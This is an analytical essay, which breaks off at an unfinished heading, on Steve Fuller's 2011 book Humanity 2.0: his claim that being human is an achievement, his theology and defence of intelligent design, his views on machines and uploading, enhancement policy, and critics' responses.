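# Steve Fuller's Humanity 2.0 (2011): its argument about what it means to be human, and how it was received

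## The book and its claim that humanity is an unfinished project

*Humanity 2.0: What It Means to Be Human Past, Present and Future* is a book by the American philosopher and sociologist Steve Fuller, published by Palgrave Macmillan on 6 October 2011. It is about what will count as human once technology can deeply alter the body or make it unnecessary. Fuller looks for the answer in the history of theology and sociology as much as in science.

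Fuller trained in the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge and Pittsburgh. He has taught at the University of Warwick in England since 1999 and became its Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology in 2011. Social epistemology studies how societies produce and organise knowledge, and Fuller treats it as a guide to how they should do so. He founded the field's journal in 1987, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Steve Fuller*. His interest in remaking the human body grew out of a European Union research project that ran from 2006 to 2009, according to *Who will recognise Humanity 2.0*, Virtual Futures' report of a talk he gave in 2011.

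*Humanity 2.0* has an introduction, "What is Humanity 2.0?", and five chapters. Chapter 1 is "Humanity Poised Between Biology and Ideology". Chapter 2, "Defining the Human", is about the social sciences and whether humanity is still their object. Chapter 3 is "A Policy Blueprint for Humanity 2.0: The Converging Technologies Agenda". The converging technologies are nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, developed together and partly to enhance people. Chapter 4, "A Theology 2.0 for Humanity 2.0", attacks neo-Darwinism, the theory of evolution that combines Darwin's natural selection with modern genetics. The concluding chapter is about finding a "Moral Horizon" and a way to "Suffer Smart in the 21st Century".

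Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend human abilities beyond their present biological limits. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* points out that its adherents also tend to have faith that the benefits will outweigh the dangers. Humanity 1.0 is Fuller's name for the human being as understood up to now, with the body we are born with. In a teleconference quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Humanity 2.0*, he called it a "taken for granted normative starting point". Humanity 2.0 is his name for humanity as it may become once technology can redesign or replace that body. In a 2011 Observer interview, *Professor*, he added that Humanity 2.0 has less to do with the power of new machines than with a state of mind in which people see their lives fulfilled in those machines.

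### Humanity as an achievement

Most of what Fuller says in the book about history and policy rests on the claim that being human is something people achieve. Birth into the species *Homo sapiens* does not secure it, and people can extend it or lose it. Malapi-Nelson's sympathetic account, *On a Study of Steve Fuller* (2018), describes humanity in this sense as a project that began in the Middle Ages and that many members of the species fail to complete. Readers can miss this argument. The reviewer in BioCentre's *Humanity 2.0* (2011) thought that Fuller had no specific thesis and wanted mainly to provoke.

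Fuller has stated the case most bluntly in essays he wrote after the book. In *Human Being=Homo Sapiens* (2014), he points out that for most of the time since the invention of writing, most members of the species have not counted as human, and that sociologists still use race, class and gender to describe how far ordinary lives fall short of an ideal of full humanity. The Greeks, he told The Observer, openly saw humanity as an elite prospect for people with the right character and training. In *Who are 'You' in the Future of Humanity?* (2022), he adds that the Greeks and Romans cared most about how a person carried himself and the Christians about how he treated others, but that both thought people became human, chiefly through education. In his account, the habit of equating the human with the species took hold only after the naturalist Carl Linnaeus coined the name *Homo sapiens* in the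 mid-eighteenth century. Fuller calls this habit "cishumanity", on the model of "cisgender", because it ranks the circumstances of birth above achievement.

The same history can also be read to mean that slaves had been human all along, and that abolitionists corrected the error of those who denied it rather than conferring a new status. In the 2022 essay, Fuller grants that one may take the record as a moral indictment of the species, but he proposes to take it as a sign that "human" has always been a vague word for which somebody has to set criteria. The record cannot settle which reading is right. His reading can easily admit other kinds of beings, but it disadvantages anyone who does not meet the criteria. In the 2014 essay, he contrasts a citizen's reciprocal rights and duties with a lesser protection from harm, and gives a child and a disabled person as examples of those who might have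 the lesser protection.

Fuller argues that if belonging to the species is not sufficient for being human, it may not be necessary either. His model is citizenship in a republic, where members admit those they are willing to treat as equals, and those born there have no privilege over those who earned their place. He would open membership to animals and machines. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Fuller's "Turing Test 2.0" would admit any being that met the criteria of the society it wished to join, whatever it was made of. Francis Remedios and Val Dusek, two scholars of Fuller's work, concluded that for him humanity would continue even if *Homo sapiens* came to an end, a sentence Malapi-Nelson quotes with approval.

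The most careful argument for this detachment is in *The art of being human* (Fuller, 2012), which uses a puzzle from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen before that date fits "grue" as well as "green", so the evidence alone cannot tell us which word to use in predictions. Fuller thinks "human" is in a similar position. Until now, the beings born as *Homo sapiens* and the beings with our distinctive powers of reasoning and reflection have been roughly the same. If those powers one day existed in silicon, or our biological descendants lost them, the two descriptions would no longer fit the same beings, and we would have to decide which we had meant. The comparison shows that the question is real, but it doesn't favour Fuller's answer. Goodman thought we are generally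 right to keep using the familiar word in predictions, a conclusion Fuller dismisses as conservative.

### Organised resistance to nature

People become human, on Fuller's view, by organising against natural selection. Remedios, who reviewed the book for the *LSE Review of Books*, names the institutions through which they have done it: Christianity, the university and the state. By taking part in projects on that scale, people can control the effects of selection or even reverse them. Redistribution of wealth through the state is essential to the idea, which is why the strain on the welfare state worries Fuller so much. Childhood vaccination is one of Fuller's own examples of a policy that raises people to full citizenship, and it shows the mechanism well. Infection would have removed some children from the population; a public programme keeps them in it, and compulsory schooling then gives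 them capacities that nature did not. (A biologist might answer that vaccination changes what selection favours and does not suspend it. Fuller's point about institutions survives the correction.)

According to Remedios, Fuller holds that the classical sociologists Marx, Durkheim and Weber all agree with him about this. The claim fits some of them better than others, and it fits Marx easily. In his half of *A debate between Steve Fuller and Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti* (2019), Fuller discusses the idea that humanity made decisive progress once people stopped fighting each other and fought together against nature. He traces it to the French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon, and through him to Marx.

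In the 2012 article, Fuller reads Weber as interested in the "room to manoeuvre" that people have in a world governed by laws. Everyone dies, yet people argue fiercely about abortion, euthanasia and suicide, as though the manner of death mattered. On Fuller's reading, Weber found our humanity in that insistence. This theory describes how individuals express themselves under necessity, but not how people resist it collectively. For that, Fuller turns to the philosopher Karl Popper and to science as a by-product of the struggle to live, which people then came to pursue for its own sake.

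A collective project of this kind needs a discipline that studies humanity, and Fuller assigns that job to the social sciences. In the abstract of the second chapter, *Defining the Human*, Fuller (2011) calls them the "party of humanity" in the academy, but he applies that description only to their past. He asks in the chapter whether they still deserve the name, now that they are losing their distinctness as a body of knowledge. Nearly half a century earlier, the French historian of ideas Michel Foucault had argued that passing historical conditions made "the human" a stable object of study, and that the object would disappear when they did. Fuller accepts much of this history but rejects the conclusion that the human will disappear. His reply to Foucault is the title of *The human is not dead; it is going to be resurrected*, an account of conference papers in History of the Human Sciences,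 and he recommends a greater embrace of technology as the means of resurrection.

### Aquinas, Duns Scotus and the word "wise"

Fuller thinks the project is open-ended because there is no fixed standard that a society could raise all its members to and then stop. His reason for rejecting such a standard comes from a medieval dispute about language.

According to Remedios's summary, Fuller holds that the project of humanity begins with John Duns Scotus, who on Fuller's reading saw humans as differing from God in degree, whereas Thomas Aquinas saw them as differing in kind. Fuller draws this contrast from their views on how words such as "wise" apply to God and to people. Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican, held that such words apply to both only by analogy. Scotus, a Franciscan of the following generation, held that they have the same sense in both cases, a doctrine known as univocity.

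Suppose a judge's neighbours call her wise. If Aquinas is right, her wisdom somewhat resembles God's but is not a smaller quantity of the same thing. Even if she studied for another five hundred years and became as wise as a human being can be, her wisdom could not be measured on the same scale as God's, because human wisdom is its own kind of thing and can have its own completion. If Scotus is right, "wise" means the same quality in the judge and in God, in different amounts. Fuller says the human condition is then "dimensionalized", so that by the same standard God is all-knowing and we are ignorant, much as darkness is the absence of light. The judge moves along that scale as she learns, and nothing in the meaning of "wise" sets a limit for human beings. If she stops, it is because of bodily limits, such as a brain that tires or a life of eighty years, which technology might change.

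"Long" means the same thing of a ruler and of an endless line, but adding inches to a ruler never makes it endless. Univocity allows that someone might surpass any given degree of human wisdom, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will, or that the person who did would be admirable in other ways. Fuller partly concedes the last point, as he finds it difficult to imagine somebody who excels equally in knowledge, power and goodness and is still human. He suggests, admitting that he is putting words in Scotus's mouth, that the three may be routes to a single destination.

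Fuller claims that scientists such as Newton drew their confidence from the biblical idea that God made humans in his own image, and that some of that confidence has outlived the belief. An unbeliever can accept this historical claim without thinking that any divine scale exists. Kristrún Gunnarsdóttir, reviewing *Humanity 2.0* for Times Higher Education (2012), complained that the book leaves agnostics with little to engage with. But agnostics need Scotus less than Fuller supposes, because anyone who thinks that wisdom depends on brains can conclude without any theology that a better brain might be wiser. The theology adds a far end to the scale, so that movement toward it counts as improvement.

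Fuller is not entirely consistent about that theology. In 2014 he wrote that equating the human being with *Homo sapiens* has a stronger basis in theology than in biology, since only the Abrahamic religions set the naked ape above every other creature. By 2019 he was arguing from the Bible that humanity became a distinct animal species only after the Fall, as a demotion, and that its earlier material form is unclear. The later reading suits his project much better.

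### Gray, Remedios and Tanzella-Nitti

The British philosopher John Gray opens *Made in Heaven*, his review for the *Literary Review*, with the suspicion that people devoted to humanity tend to dislike human beings. He recalls Joseph Conrad's remark that H. G. Wells wanted to improve people without caring for them. Gray's evidence is secular humanists' hostility to religion. He argues that every culture has religion and no other animal has anything like it, so anyone who despises it despises something central to the human animal. Such humanists must therefore love an ideal creature that "has never existed (and fortunately never will)". He sees transhumanists as the radicals who have accepted this logic.

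The evidence does not count against Fuller, who himself puts religion at the root of humanity. The conclusion may still apply to him, because he does measure people against an ideal. That would hardly embarrass him, since a project aims at something that does not exist yet. His ideal has also had at least some living examples. The 2012 article names Newton and Goethe as exemplars and asks whether they would, given the chance, accept our successors as their heirs. If they would recoil, we can disown those successors, concede that there are now two humanities with a common ancestor, or give up the word "humanity". But a standard set by Newton and Goethe is far from the ordinary animal Gray defends, and on that point Gray's suspicion stands.

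Remedios is friendlier to the book, but he questions Fuller's tendency to present past and future as a single movement. Fuller told The Observer that plant breeding, eyeglasses and telescopes already belong to this movement, and that what is coming is "a step change but it's the same story". Remedios replies that even with converging technologies there is no linear progression from humanity to transhumanism, and that it is difficult to say whether transhumanism will occur. He does not elaborate, but glasses restore a capacity that most people have, so their success is poor evidence that a person's thought could be moved out of the body altogether. Fuller concedes part of this in a 2012 article, where he describes three separate futures for the word "human", driven by ecological, biomedical and cybernetic interests, and wants educated judgement rather than the market to choose among them.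 People have long used tools to exceed their bodies, but that does not show which of these futures they will take.

Remedios also doubts that Fuller can answer the charge of "playing God". For Fuller, a scientist who engineers life takes part in God's mind, as Bacon, Newton and Mendel did, and so does not intrude on God's role. Remedios thinks it would be very hard to persuade people of this, because many side with Aquinas in believing that humans and God differ in kind and that creating life should be left to God. They also fear that engineering life may do more harm than good. Remedios offers no survey to show how many people hold Aquinas's view, and its popularity would not make it true. Still, unpopularity is a bigger problem for Fuller than for most philosophers, because he defines humanity as a collective project, and such a project is in trouble if much of the public refuses to join.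 Fuller's appeal to Scotus also doesn't address the fear of harm, which does not depend on theology.

Fuller's deepest disagreement is with Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti, an Italian priest and theologian who first trained as an astronomer. Fuller opened their 2019 debate by urging the Catholic Church to take a more adventurous approach to nature, including human nature, citing the medieval religious orders as a precedent. Tanzella-Nitti does not object to science itself. He says that discovering the laws of nature and using them to make the earth more habitable is part of the task God gave to humanity. But he argues that progress means movement towards an end, so one must know the end before calling any change progress. For a Christian, he says, that end is Christ, in whom human progress has already reached its summit. He therefore regards what is human as "a good and a value to be preserved and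 shared", not as a goal to be achieved. In his view, freedom has to respect the foundations of what a creature is, and people who deny those foundations build nothing, though they may have the illusion of progress.

This contradicts Fuller's first claim, but he begins his reply by agreeing that human progress properly means approaching a goal. He calls this "progress to" and distinguishes it from "progress from", in which one can measure the distance from the starting point without knowing the destination. He regards "progress to" as genuine improvement and "progress from" as mere enhancement, and says people regularly confuse the two, for instance when they mistake greater convenience for a better life. He even accepts that material and spiritual success are independent measures. He disagrees with Tanzella-Nitti about how much anyone knows about the goal. The divine standard he takes from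 Scotus does not refer to any particular material form, so it cannot require the present human body. People also come to understand a goal better as they approach it, and may find that it is not quite what they had thought. Fuller compares the search to Popper's picture of climbers on different paths to a summit hidden in cloud. He concludes that we should keep an open mind about what a good life will mean for people in the future.

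Fuller's reply does not answer Tanzella-Nitti, whose standard is charity and the dignity of a child of God, and who never claims that either depends on a particular anatomy. It would answer someone who wanted to protect the body for its own sake. The reply also weakens Fuller's initial distinction between improvement and mere enhancement. If, as he says, the value of the route taken can be determined only at the end, then people deciding whether to make a given change to the human body cannot tell whether it is an improvement or merely an enhancement.

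## Two rival pictures of the human: evolved animal or self-designing mind

Fuller thinks we hold two conflicting ideas of what humans are. Remedios describes Fuller's diagnosis as a "bipolar disorder" between our animal nature, which Fuller classes as biology, and our search for a way to transcend nature, which he classes as ideology. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, represents the animal side, and Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and expects people to move their minds into computers, represents the other.

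Tim Jones, in Communicate Science's *Book Review*, finds the same division in the book's second chapter. On the naturalistic view, people see themselves as one animal among others, embedded in nature. Those who hold the religious view see themselves as separate from the animals and want to preserve whatever makes them special, which was once the soul and may now be a microchip or a robot. Fuller clearly sympathizes with the religious view. In a passage that Progress Educational Trust quotes, he calls Darwinism "a much greater threat than Christianity or Islam" to the special moral standing of humanity.

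### Who counts at each end

Singer argues that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's equal pain, so belonging to our species earns nobody extra consideration. The Progress Educational Trust reviewer describes the future at this end of the scale as one that values all life equally, but Singer asks only for equal consideration of equal interests. On his view, a plant has no interests to consider, and a creature that can make plans may lose more by dying than one that cannot. Animals gain standing if they can suffer, and a machine would gain it only if it could feel, however well it talked. People without enhancements lose no standing, since they can suffer as much as people who have them.

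At Kurzweil's end, the powers of the mind matter most. If moral standing depends only on them, a machine that has them is our equal and an animal counts only as far as it shares them. Fuller sees that this would put unenhanced people in an awkward position. He told the podcaster Luke Robert Mason in *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2020) that once a few uploaded minds are working better in silicon, people will ask why we need biological bodies at all. He thinks automation in medicine and law already raises a version of the question. Jones points to a related scenario in the book, in which a person born without the latest upgrades is "always already disabled", and expects it to hit the poor hardest.

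Fuller and Singer both deny that species membership settles who counts. Singer replaces it with the capacity to suffer, and Fuller with achievement that fellow citizens recognise. The difference matters most for those who can feel but cannot achieve much, such as a person with severe dementia. Singer gives her the same claim as anyone else to be spared pain, though notoriously not always the same claim to life. Fuller's republic might offer her only its lesser protection from harm.

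Fuller's republic falls between the two ends of the scale. Animals may join if they meet a standard, but not because they suffer. In the 2020 interview he admits how hard it would be to find a standard for members with such different needs and ways of flourishing, when modern politics has struggled to secure equality among people who differ only in race, class or gender. He calls this *the* political challenge for transhumanism and leaves it unresolved.

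### Changing the body or leaving it

Transhumanists agree that human powers should be extended, but they disagree about whether this requires keeping the human body. Fuller illustrates the disagreement in *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura* (2013) by asking the reader to imagine that geneticists in 1900 had known how to make a much faster horse. Travellers would then have had a real choice between the new horse and the car. The horse would have needed more feed and produced more manure, but society already knew how to cope with both. The car offered speed and endurance, but it had unfamiliar drawbacks, since it polluted the air and enclosed the traveller. In fact, people assumed that the horse had reached its limits, and Henry Ford persuaded them to change what they wanted from transport.

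The biologist Julian Huxley, who Fuller says coined the word "transhumanism", is like an investor in better horses. He wanted to improve our genes but never imagined replacing our carbon-based bodies. Kurzweil and those who think like him are more like Henry Ford, who replaced the horse with the car. They regard the body as a platform for certain "functionalities" that another medium may perform better. Fuller grants that few people share Kurzweil's dream of uploading a mind by 2050. But he takes the time people spend online as a sign that they are beginning to find the meaning of their lives in virtual reality, and he thinks this gives investors a reason to fund the research.

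Fuller compares replacing a brain with a computer to replacing a horse with a car. The traveller is still the same person after changing vehicles, but the comparison assumes, without showing, that someone whose brain is replaced would be too. Time spent online is also weak evidence, because people still use their eyes and fingers when they are online, and they still need to eat.

By 2020 Fuller had replaced Huxley with Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who hopes to keep people alive indefinitely in the bodies they were born with. De Grey and Kurzweil have signed the same manifestos, but Fuller considers their projects "completely contrary" because they rest on different ideas of what a human being is. De Grey's project appeals to people who think that living in a human body, with its senses, is essential to being human. Kurzweil's makes sense to those who think of humanity as a set of powers,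 which education has always had to impose on a resistant body. De Grey's successors would therefore still be the same humanity because they lived the same kind of life, while Kurzweil's would be so because they could do the same things, only better.

Fuller's own standard is closer to Kurzweil's, and by that standard de Grey's route could fail even if people's bodies stayed recognisably human. One of the abilities Fuller values most is changing our minds radically, which he thinks depends on new generations who lack the memories of the old. If nobody dies or forgets, there may be few children, and they will grow up among elders with perfect recall. Fuller calls this a nightmare for the young. People might then lose something that had distinguished them from other animals.

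Kurzweil's route has a different weakness. Fuller calls current talk of uploading philosophically problematic because people do not understand how consciousness could become a stream of information that a machine could keep processing. This may not matter for Fuller's purposes, since machines with our powers could carry on humanity even if no human being were ever uploaded. But his account of humanity offers nothing to someone who hopes to survive by uploading.

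### Chatbots and the human standard

Machines that imitate particular people have made the question less remote. In 2020 Fuller discussed companies that use a dead person's messages, photographs and recordings to generate new ones in the same style, and he expected people to start asking how this differs from uploading a mind. In early 2023 a former student who ran a voicebot company interviewed ChatGPT as Fuller and asked Fuller to assess the answers. Fuller describes this in his contribution to *AI and the future of humanity* by Peters, Jackson and colleagues (2023). He says the answers would have earned a high mark in a student's paper, though not a genius's, and that he would have taken the interview for one he had given on autopilot.

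Fuller concludes that we hold machines to a standard we rarely apply to one another. If we did not know that the speaker was a machine, we might well accept what it said. Turing suspected that humans are biased in favour of carbon, much as they are biased by class and race, and Fuller agrees. People learned to recognise intelligence from behaviour long before they knew the brain's role in it. Words such as "code", "script" and "protocol" already describe human thinking as well as programs. He advises humans to drop this "substrate bias" and "raise their game".

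This is a good argument against excluding a machine because of what it is made of. But it does not show that ChatGPT belongs in the republic, where members take on duties towards each other. A system does not take on duties by producing a passable imitation of Fuller on demand. The argument also lowers the status of people as readily as it raises that of machines. Fuller says that our everyday sense of humanity comes down to competence in a repertoire. His example is the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, whom an AI program has placed in an endless simulated conversation with the film director Werner Herzog. Fuller says that if Žižek sued, he would be protecting his brand, not his humanity. That is a bleak view of a man's own voice from a writer who considers being human the highest achievement.

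His emphasis had shifted by November 2025, when he appeared on FUTURES Podcast's *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2025). He argued that generative AI is not foreign to humanity, because it draws on what people have written. He estimated that about 80 per cent of academic publications go uncited or unread, and he hopes AI will search them without academics' prejudices about which subjects are worth pursuing. In this account AI helps humanity use its own knowledge and is not a candidate for membership in humanity. The two positions are compatible, because something people made from their own writings could still earn a place among them. In 2023 Fuller suggested that AI systems might outgrow our biases as children outgrow their parents' mistakes, which comes close to regarding them as heirs.

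### The argument against neo-Darwinism

An ambition to redesign the mind or build new ones requires confidence that minds like ours can understand how nature works. Fuller believes that neo-Darwinism is using up the confidence that Newton's generation drew from religion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Science on the modern scale, which aims to explain the whole universe, needs people who believe that nature is intelligible to minds like theirs.
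2. That belief came from the doctrine that God made humans in his own image.
3. Neo-Darwinism, which treats the human mind as one more product of natural selection, cannot sustain it.
4. Therefore we should promote a broadly Abrahamic outlook in order to motivate scientists.

Fuller calls the conclusion the most controversial part of his position. He says that actively promoting such a perspective is "necessary to motivate students to undertake lives in science" (p. 180, quoted by Jones). The same perspective is the core of his version of intelligent design, the claim that nature shows the work of a designing mind. He identifies that mind with a version of the Abrahamic God's and says that the scientist aspires to enter it (p. 187).

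Fuller defends the third premise with a puzzle from Huxley, that humans are the first species to know that evolution has happened. In *Our Digital Futures*, an interview with Joseph Savirimuthu, he says this should trouble a true Darwinian, who ought to expect our knowledge to help us survive. He says we have instead used science to try to understand everything everywhere, which has brought world wars and nuclear weapons along with its benefits. In 2020 he argued that an animal that lived as Darwin described would stay in balance with its surroundings and would not build spaceships, and he challenged evolutionary psychologists to explain why we do. His own explanation, taken from Augustine, is that human beings are failed gods and not superior animals.

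Darwinians answer that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants and does not reward restraint. Darwin took from Thomas Malthus the idea that populations press against their food supply, so his theory can account for a species that overreaches. Also, not every use of a trait has to be adaptive. Jones suggests that curiosity evolved because it was useful, and that cosmology is a misfire of the same tendency that people enjoy. This is speculative, but it shows that the puzzle has a possible solution without God.

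### Newton's motives and a student's

The second premise is about the past, and Fuller's case is strongest there. Isaac Newton did think that he was studying God's work. Fuller told Savirimuthu that belief in the Abrahamic God plainly motivated the leaps of faith and the defiance of common sense that early science required, and that other historians don't say so because they want a quiet life. That is unfair to them. Fuller himself explains in Intelligent Design the Future's *Professor Steve Fuller on the Rich Tradition of Intelligent Design* that historians began around the 1960s to revise the old story of a war between science and religion, and to give theology a larger part in the history of science.

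Yet almost everyone in Newton's England believed in God, including the many who took no interest in physics. Belief may have shaped how Newton understood his work, but it can't by itself explain why he did it and his neighbours did not. Jones makes a similar point, saying that Newton had only religion to explain anything. Fuller argues in the book that religion could still have been necessary even if naturalism eventually absorbs every insight it inspired. That is correct, but it doesn't show that religion was in fact necessary.

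The claim that scientists still need this belief is much weaker, because many work without it. Jones objects that plenty of neo-Darwinists work on string theory and particle physics, subjects with no obvious use for survival. Remedios adds that many Western scientists have no Abrahamic motive and that scientists in China and India did not grow up as Christians.

Fuller also makes a more cautious version of the claim. He told Savirimuthu that without the Abrahamic motive it is unclear whether such risky and comprehensive science would "make any sense". If we valued science only as an instrument, he argues, we would worry far more about getting our money's worth and avoiding losses. This argument concerns the justification of science as a whole, so the existence of atheist physicists does not refute it. But it does not support his conclusion about students. People can devote their lives to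 work without ever settling its ultimate justification, and a person who thinks knowledge is worth having for its own sake already has a reason that is neither instrumental nor religious.

Fuller's own heroes make his position harder to defend. Julian Huxley helped to found neo-Darwinism and did not believe in a personal God, yet he thought that humans had a duty to direct evolution. Fuller says that the Huxley family saw something fundamentally correct in the religious hope of immortality, so he could reply that Julian was still drawing on religion. But in the 2020 interview, he presents Friedrich Nietzsche as the futurist we need now because Nietzsche accepted that God was dead and refused to settle for being an animal. If Nietzsche could hold both views, a chemistry student can also reject God and still want to be more than an animal.

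### Dover and the "fair run"

Fuller had made the historical part of this case in a federal court in Pennsylvania in 2005. He testified for the school board in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, in which parents challenged the board's policy of telling biology pupils about intelligent design. By his account, he addressed whether intelligent design has a basis in the history of science, and said that it does. Sarkar, in *Science v. Religion?*, a review of Fuller's 2007 book on the subject, reports that Fuller also argued that the modern theory belongs in the science curriculum because much of Western science has its roots in ideas of design.

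That conclusion does not follow. Newton spent years on alchemy, but chemistry teachers need not therefore present it as a rival to the periodic table. The judge ruled that intelligent design was a form of creationism, not science, and that the policy breached the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. He repeatedly cited Fuller's testimony against the side that had called Fuller as a witness.

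Fuller was always a critical ally of the movement. In *Schools for the Enlightenment or epiphany?*, an article he wrote soon after the trial, he complains that its advocates rely too heavily on neo-Darwinism's weaknesses and treat God as a mysterious filler of gaps. He would prefer "a principled architect whose example we might follow". This idea fits the rest of his philosophy, since people who share the architect's kind of mind can take over the work of design.

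It is less clear whether Fuller believes in a designer. *Education Guardian interviews Prof Steve Fuller* (2006) reports that he did not personally favour intelligent design but wanted it to have a "fair run for its money". He considered the question of evolution unsettled, though he acknowledged that Darwinism had the most evidence. He was very sympathetic to Christian ideas but did not go to church. Five years later, on page 177 of *Humanity 2.0*, he called himself "one of the constructors of intelligent design theory" and said he was no longer commenting from the sidelines.

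Fuller may have changed his mind between the two. He may also see no conflict, since a scholar can help build a theory to find out what it can do. But a call for a fair contest appeals to an impartial standard, and it is less persuasive coming from one of the contestants. Promoting a belief because it motivates people raises another problem. The belief that God made our minds fit to understand nature can encourage a student only if she thinks it is true, and a teacher who recommends it because it encourages students gives her no reason to think so.

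Jones notices that Fuller sometimes asks for much less in the book. On page 182 Fuller describes a "civic religion" of science that is religious in two ways. It sets findings within the larger significance of things, and it requires faith in the sense of perseverance. An atheist could accept both. Read this way, the proposal is harmless, but it no longer requires the God of page 187, and a teacher could carry it out with a good biography of Marie Curie. Fuller plainly wants more. In *Science Without Expertise* (2014), he recalls telling a conference on the philosophy of religion that he had an abiding interest in God, as opposed to religion.

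### Gunnarsdóttir, Saini and the letter about Teilhard

Part of Gunnarsdóttir's complaint on behalf of agnostics is that the book promises comprehensive resources but supplies mainly those of believers. Fuller argues that scientists can study living things and fossils without a theory of evolution. She replies that even if they can, it does not follow that they need a deity. She also complains that he considers only technological progress, and that believers accuse any outsider who speaks of purpose of secretly being a believer too. That last complaint bears on the reply about Huxley's borrowed faith, because if every atheist with an ambition counts as a secret believer, no atheist could be evidence against Fuller.

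Fuller answered in a short letter to *Times Higher Education*. He allowed her to dismiss his theology, though he found her alternative "mysterious". But he denied that he was against evolution. He wrote that he was anti-Darwinian, and that one of the book's heroes was Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought that evolution was moving towards ever greater consciousness and would converge on a final point, which he identified with Christ. Fuller's distinction is sound, since one can accept that species descend from earlier species and still reject Darwin's explanation of how. But it doesn't address her main charge, because she had asked what the book offers people without faith, and Teilhard's view of evolution was itself religious.

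The science journalist Angela Saini, who reviewed the book for *New Humanist*, thought Fuller was "grinding the same axe" as in *Dissent over Descent*, his 2008 book on intelligent design. She had hoped for a discussion of neuroscience and synthetic biology, but found that he glossed over the most interesting new research. Her complaint about repetition is fair about the theology, although *Humanity 2.0* uses the earlier argument for a new purpose, to support the redesign of human beings. She declined to dispute the details because she doubted that he would ever change his mind. He has not changed it about Dover, at least, and still defends the school board's policy in Luskin's *20 Years After Dover* (2026), a podcast interview. He has been more accommodating about transhumanism. When a listener asked in 2020 whether schools should teach it in science or in religious education, Fuller chose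 religious education, saying that a science class would not tolerate it.

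## The policy for enhancing people and sharing the benefits

Chapter 3 discusses what governments should do about a humanity that can redesign itself. Fuller had already worked out much of the material in *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies* (Fuller, 2009), which he wrote for the European Union project. He developed it in a 2012 article that shares the book's title and that he describes as the core of the chapter.

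The converging technologies became a government programme in 2002, with a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Mihail Roco, the engineer in charge of the foundation's nanotechnology programmes, and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge wrote the report. Nanotechnology works at the scale of a billionth of a metre, which Fuller describes as the smallest at which people can manipulate matter without running into quantum indeterminacy. A particle that clears fat from an artery may be only a modest advance in chemistry, but Roco and Bainbridge hoped that such advances would lead to larger ones in biology, computing and finally the study of the mind. Fuller insists that convergence in this sense is more than collaboration, because the disciplines become less distinct and begin to plan their work around each other.

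The programme also had more practical purposes. In *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues, 2014), Fuller told philosophy students that the end of the Cold War had left the abstract sciences exposed to budget cuts, so their defenders had to offer the public some personal benefit. Governments also faced rising pension and health costs, and people who stayed healthy for longer could work longer and need less treatment. Fuller told Savirimuthu that this was "one of the smartest government-based science policy proposals ever". Jones, in Communicate Science, said "no thanks" to the prospect of working longer for a deferred pension. The savings are also uncertain. If a treatment adds ten years to people's lives and they work for only three of them, the state may pay more in pensions than it gains in taxes.

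### American performance and European welfare

The American report was about "improving human performance", which Fuller takes to mean making individuals and their children smarter and stronger. On his account, American policymakers hold that goal fixed and fund whatever research is already giving good returns. Their policy is proactionary, meaning that they treat calculated risk as the way to progress. The European reply, a 2004 report edited by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, referred to shaping future societies. European policymakers gave the state a larger role in steering researchers and protecting the public. They took a precautionary approach, putting the avoidance of harm first.

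Jones sums up the difference as one between a hands-off American concern with returns on investment and European state control for the sake of welfare. Fuller's 2009 account is less clear-cut, because the European Commission also complained that its scientists were not entrepreneurial enough and wanted science education to come closer to business. Europe was therefore trying to bring more inventions to market while watching more closely over the people who bought them, and Fuller expected producers and consumers to end up in court. He finds the American position unclear because "improvement" might mean any deliberate change to genes or nerves, or only a beneficial one, and it would be hard to tell which had occurred. He concludes that the American policy implicitly depends on people seeing their own bodies as sites of experimentation.

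Fuller traces the two attitudes to two crises in paying for the welfare state. In the 1970s, experts thought that people consumed too much and that nature set a hard limit, so they called for smaller populations. From the 1990s, they worried that too few people would be producing enough to support the retired, and nature came to look like an obstacle that technology could overcome. In Fuller's view, Europe was still responding to the second crisis with the attitude it had formed in the first.

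### Five reasons and the computer

In the 2012 article, Fuller gives five reasons why humanity must renegotiate its collective identity:

1. Digital technology shapes everyday life and the way people understand themselves.
2. Biotechnology promises to extend the human condition, perhaps into a "trans-" or "post-" human phase.
3. People are more conscious of ecology, largely because they fear a global catastrophe.
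4. They are also more aware of how closely humans resemble other animals, which revives doubts about any purely natural definition of the human.
5. Human sympathy is moving towards animals and even androids at a time when national health budgets are under perhaps unprecedented strain.

These do not all favour enhancement. Someone moved by the third and fourth might well conclude that humans should take up less room. The fifth is the most awkward for a government, because a health service that cannot treat everyone has to decide who counts as a patient, and voters may care more about a dog they know than about a stranger.

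Fuller builds the first half of the article on the claim that the computer changed the human condition more than any other innovation of the twentieth century. Antibiotics and the contraceptive pill probably did more to change how people lived and died, so the case for the computer has to be that it changed what people think they are. Fuller makes this case in his 2009 article. Scientists first used computers to imitate living things, but researchers in artificial life came to regard their programs as living in the same sense as flesh and blood. Life then became a pattern that could exist in several materials.

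Fuller's example comes from the Dover trial. An expert witness for the parents described Avida, a program whose digital organisms copy themselves and mutate, as evidence for natural selection. Fuller says the judge accepted this and so gave evolution in silicon the same standing as evolution in carbon, perhaps without realising it. That reads a lot into the ruling, since a judge can accept a program as evidence of how a process works without thinking anything in it is alive.

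In LSE's *Transhumanism and the future of capitalism*, Fuller observes that computers now mediate both work and the rest of life, which blurs the boundary between them. Welfare legislation had relied on that boundary, because it let people sell their labour without giving the buyer control over their whole lives.

### From the potential to the virtual

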